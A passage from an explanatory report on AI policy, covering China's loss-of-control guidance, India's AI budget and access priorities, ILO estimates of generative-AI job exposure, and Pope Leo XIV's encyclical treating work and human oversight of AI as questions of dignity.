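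China has detailed guidance on loss of control but fewer specific duties. The second version of its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, added preventing loss of control to its principles. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls in general terms for better monitoring of AI risks and stronger safety supervision. Companies that offer chatbots to the public face binding security assessments, but these focus heavily on political and other prohibited content.

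### India's priorities and the International Labour Organization

India, a lower-middle-income country, used its summit to argue that poorer countries need affordable access to AI. The New Delhi declaration calls for cheaper computing resources, better internet connections, open-source applications and training. On this view, a country can fail its people by leaving them without AI as well as by letting AI harm them.

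India's AI budget shows the same order of priorities. The IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024, has about 103.7 billion rupees ($1.25 billion). About 44% of this is for computing power, 8.5% for skills and 0.2% for safe and trusted AI. Chips cost much more than research, so the percentages exaggerate the difference in concern, but the safety share is still only about $2.5 million.

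Estimates from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, help explain why poorer countries might fear being left out of AI more than losing jobs to it. In 2025 the ILO estimated that 34% of jobs in high-income countries were in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, compared with 11% in low-income countries. People in poorer countries do less office work, so AI can take over or speed up fewer of their tasks. India is unusual because its technology and outsourcing industry employs more than five million people, many of whom do work that AI can now do.

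The ILO found that one in four workers worldwide was in an exposed occupation, but only 3.3% of employment was in the most exposed category. It therefore expects AI to transform more jobs than it eliminates. The agency wants governments, employers and unions to negotiate over how workplaces introduce AI, and it supports training and social protection for those affected. The 3.3% figure is less reassuring because it predates most of the recent progress in AI agents. The ILO can't impose its recommendations, since its conventions bind only the countries that ratify them. It says little about extinction because its responsibility is work, so this shouldn't be taken as a ranking of the two concerns.

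### Work and control as one question of dignity

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), treats work and human control of AI as one question of human dignity. Leo took his name partly from Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* defended workers' rights during industrialisation.

Catholic social teaching regards work as a way for people to develop their abilities and contribute to society, as well as a source of income. On this view, the economists' usual remedy is incomplete, because people would still lose something important even if a government replaced every lost wage. The same emphasis on dignity is a reason to keep humans responsible for serious decisions, even when an AI system would make fewer mistakes. People who care mainly about income or accuracy may not accept either conclusion, and the argument is little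 help in deciding whether to spend the next dollar on retraining or on safety research.

In October 2026 the Pope told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News. He said many of the ethical principles for AI were already known, and that the world needed institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. None of the four summits created an institution with enforcement powers.
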